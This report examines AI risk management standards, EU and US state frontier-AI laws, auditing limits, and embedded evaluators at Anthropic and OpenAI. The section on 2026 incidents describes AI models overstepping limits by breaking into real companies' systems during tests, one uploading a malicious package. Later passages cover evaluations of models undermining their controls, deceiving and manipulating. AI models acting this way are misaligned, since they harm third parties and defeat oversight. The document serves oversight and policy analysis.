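An auditor from a certification body usually reviews the company's documents first and then checks whether staff follow them. Certificates normally last three years, with smaller audits in between. At the company with the hiring filter, the auditor would ask for the limit of 50 extra wrongful rejections, the test results, the record of who accepted the residual risk of 40, and evidence that recruiters review the rejections. If nobody had accepted that risk, the company would have to correct the omission.

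The auditor has little basis for objecting to the risk limit itself, because the company sets it. If managers at the developer in the hospital example formally accept a 1% chance of an attack that injures 500 patients, the developer can release its model and keep its certificate. The standard at least makes the decision harder to hide, because the developer must assess the harm to patients and record that managers accepted the risk.

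Frontier developers could have real trouble meeting the requirement to design their risk assessment so that repeated assessments "can produce consistent, valid and comparable results". With current methods, two teams at one developer might well assess the same model and put the yearly chance of a successful attack at 1% and 10%. An auditor could then reasonably ask whether the process meets the requirement.

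The organisation also decides which of its activities the management system covers. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had an accredited certificate, Google has obtained one for cloud services, and Microsoft has obtained one for some of its Copilot products. Customers should read the scope before relying on a certificate, since one for an office assistant may not cover the team that trained the underlying model. Whatever the scope, the auditor examines how the company manages AI and does not test what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone break into a hospital network.

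Two related standards came out in 2025. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on the impact assessments that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, which must cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the certification bodies, including their auditors' knowledge of AI. Anthropic was certified before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, so its certifier had to work from the general rules for auditing management systems.

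### ISO/IEC 23894 in European law

When CEN/CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 23894 as a European standard, the standards bodies of 34 countries had to adopt it nationally by August 2024 and withdraw any conflicting standards. These duties fall only on the standards bodies, so the adoption doesn't require European companies to follow the standard.

Following ISO/IEC 23894 doesn't give a company a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because only a harmonised standard, such as EN 18286 on quality management, does that.

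ISO/IEC 23894 is poorly suited to showing compliance with the AI Act because it contains no requirements and uses the organisational definition of risk, whereas the Act uses the safety definition. Analysts at the Commission's Joint Research Centre raised this objection while Europe was planning its own standards, and it is a major reason for drafting prEN 18228. A company can still use ISO/IEC 23894 to organise its work, but it will have to show separately that it has dealt with harm to people.

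### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to meet those duties. Its Safety and Security chapter contains a full risk process, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises.

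| Step | What signatories commit to | How ISO/IEC 23894 differs |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Set points that trigger tests, define risk tiers, forecast when models will pass the highest tier reached so far, and review the framework at least yearly | Sets no dates or trigger points |
| Identification | Search systematically for risks, and also assess a fixed list | Recommends only the search |
| Analysis | Combine model evaluations with other evidence, model the scenarios, and estimate likelihood and severity | Similar, but with no specific advice on testing models |
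| Acceptance | Use measurable tiers with safety margins, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | Refers to ISO 31000 for the comparison |
| Treatment | Add safeguards throughout the model's life and reassess the risk | Similar, but an organisation may accept a risk above its limit after weighing the benefits |
| Reporting | Send the regulator a report before release, and report serious incidents by set deadlines | Recommends records, which can stay inside the organisation |

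The fixed list covers loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The added search for other risks is missing from most developers' frameworks.

The Code is also more specific than the Berkeley profile about safety margins. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a margin has to allow for abilities that emerge after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. In the hospital example, a developer that considers a model unacceptable once it can complete 10 of the 20 stages of a simulated attack would have to explain why acting at 6 or 8 stages leaves enough room for all three.

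The developer still chooses the risk tiers and decides which one is unacceptable, but it must justify these choices to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Within five business days of confirming its framework, it must also give the office an unredacted copy, which few other readers have had. The office can't tell from the framework alone whether a 1% limit is right, but it can ask why the developer didn't choose 0.1%, and the developer must answer.

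#### What signing means

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act makes the underlying duties mandatory. The Act lets a provider rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A provider that doesn't follow the Code has to show compliance by other adequate means. In 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

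The Code doesn't give its signatories the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. No harmonised standard covers these duties yet, and prEN 18228 deals with AI systems rather than models, so the Code may keep its role for some time.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to follow a year later. Those powers include requesting information, getting access to models and ordering recalls. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

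### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the first American law on frontier AI to refer to standards. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework.

The official summary from the Governor of California (2025) describes a framework that explains how the company "has incorporated" national and international standards. The statute is looser. The copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices. A developer could arguably meet this requirement by writing that it consulted ISO/IEC 23894 and found little of use for frontier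 models. The law names no standard, and an analysis for the California Assembly confirms that the bill prescribed none for these disclosures.

SB 53 does more to make the frameworks binding. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though only the state's Attorney General can sue. A company's voluntary promise is therefore legally binding for as long as it stays in the framework.

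The penalty is small for companies of this size. Delaying the model in the hospital example would cost its developer $20 million, so it would save money by breaking its framework and paying the maximum fine for one violation. The law also gives developers a reason to promise less, because it is hard to prove that a developer violated a commitment like "we may consider further safeguards".

Developers can also change their frameworks, but if a change is material, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. xAI and Google DeepMind gave no reasons when they weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025. They would now have to give reasons, though those reasons could be poor.

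#### Fifty people, and no human in charge

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Its casualty threshold is much lower than the thousands of deaths or grave injuries in OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm. The law gives no probability, so developers have to decide when a risk is "material".

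The hospital attack might fall outside SB 53's definition even though it could injure 500 patients. The law covers expert-level help from a model with weapons of mass destruction, but it covers cyberattacks only when the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Criminals who plan the attack and use the model for technical help at each step are arguably supervising it. The definition probably does apply if they give an AI agent a general goal and leave it to work overnight. A developer that limited its framework to SB 53's definition could therefore leave out attacks that people direct step by step.

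#### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require such audits.

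### What could an auditor measure against?

An auditor of a frontier developer has several documents to work from, but none defines an acceptable level of catastrophic risk. By contrast, an accountant can check a company's profit because accounting rules define profit.

| Document | What an auditor could establish | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own framework | Whether it ran the promised tests on time | Whether it promised enough |
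| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the right managers accepted the residual risk | Whether they should have |
| The EU's Code of Practice | Whether the risk tiers are measurable and have safety margins | Whether the tiers are in the right place |

Checks like those in the middle column are worth having. Anthropic found in its own first-year review that some of its tests could not establish the safety buffer it had promised. A competent auditor might have noticed this earlier, without relying on the company to admit it.

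Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. Companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Good results on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on them. An auditor could confirm that a developer reported its test scores accurately and still not know whether the model is safe.

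This objection is strong against audits that end with a verdict of "safe", but weaker against audits of dates, records and sign-offs, which may be most of what Illinois can expect in 2028. The danger is that the public will mistake these audits for a verdict of safety, as people sometimes do with ISO certificates.

Another option is to write better standards for auditors to use. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that a federal law should let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards, whereas under California's law the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. The department makes these recommendations after reviewing the definitions of terms such as "frontier model" each year, taking international standards into account. A federal agency with the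 powers ARI proposes would still face the gaps in the science that Cotra describes. It could start by requiring procedures and add limits on risk once there was a credible way to measure it.

### Incidents that nobody had to report

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 tested how outsiders learn of failures. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real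 companies' systems during tests, and OpenAI's model had broken into Hugging Face.

General risk standards would have done little to reveal these events. ISO/IEC 23894 recommends that organisations learn from incidents elsewhere, but not that they report their own. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 includes a plan for telling an AI system's users about incidents, but the companies whose systems the models entered were not necessarily users of those models.

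SB 53 does require reports, normally within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The four Anthropic cases probably didn't qualify. In the text AGORA reproduces, a "critical safety incident" can be any of these:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
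- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

No injuries were reported, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic found no concealment. A model that breaks into a stranger's computer because it mistakenly treats the computer as part of an exercise seems to fit none of the four. New York's shorter deadline will help only with events that meet the state's definition.

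Even when developers report incidents, the public may learn little. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary without names. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed report on a hacking incident could help other attackers. But another developer would have learned much more from a warning to check that its test environment isn't connected to the internet than from a count of incidents a year later.

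The EU's Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, such as two days for those affecting critical infrastructure. It is broader in one respect, because a near miss that reveals a systemic risk can also oblige a signatory to review its framework. Near misses, where a model does something dangerous but by luck nobody gets hurt, may be the most informative AI incidents, and regulators elsewhere could easily copy this provision.

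#### Why testing the finished model would not have helped

Outside testers have often received a model only shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Models can also cause harm while a company is using them internally, and many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

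The Anthropic cases support the point about procedures. An outside tester with ordinary access to the finished model would have had no reason to look at the network settings of Anthropic's test environment. An evaluator working inside the company with permission to read its logs might have looked. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become such an evaluator, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

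Evaluators can make the same mistakes as developers because they run similar tests. After the incidents, METR (2026) did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that any agents had hacked third parties. It also disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they got no sensitive information. Evaluators with deeper access will hold more secrets, which makes them more attractive targets.

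### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR was starting to get "employee-like access". Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so outsiders should see the evidence and report their conclusions.

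EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides which passages fall within them.

#### More access, more redactions

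Two METR reports show how these terms work in practice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms, which allowed Anthropic to redact anything or block publication, but Anthropic did neither. Two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

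The later team had better terms, but its report was more heavily redacted. This is probably because the team saw far more confidential data, whereas Jurkovic and colleagues based their fairly brief review only on Anthropic's internal Risk Report and so had little to redact.

METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, state that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and list in a table the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than silent editing because readers know that METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold, and that they haven't seen most of the reasons.

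But METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have interpreted the same data differently, but no other expert outside the arrangement can see it. The public has to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it, though that trust is reasonable. Redactions also slow the writing of standards, because a committee can't agree on how to measure the acceleration of AI research from evidence it isn't allowed to see.

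Anthropic said its redactions were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate worry if faster AI progress is itself dangerous, but a company would also want to withhold such information for purely commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. It would be better if someone other than Anthropic settled disputes over what belongs in a protected category.

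#### OpenAI's narrower pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Its protocols also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution.

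Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether its models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. They will look at whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

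Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. An evaluator with a fixed scope can only find problems in the places that the company agreed to open, whereas an employee who noticed an unmonitored model in another department could ask about it.

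Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and soon used it. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this. Without the right to disclose such limits, a report that found no serious problems might have looked much more reassuring than it was.

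#### Who pays the evaluators?

Anthropic also has an agreement with the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic is paying the firm that will evaluate it, and that Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

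An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to phrase bad news gently. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, but the staff doing the evaluation may still want to keep the work.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. American national banks pay for their examiners through fees to a government agency, which assigns the examiners and can order a bank to change what it does. METR's team can publish its conclusions but can't order Anthropic to do anything.

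Anthropic also concedes that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. This would be a good subject for a standards committee, because it concerns access, independence and reporting, which change much more slowly than test methods. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support such evaluators, including who should fund them.
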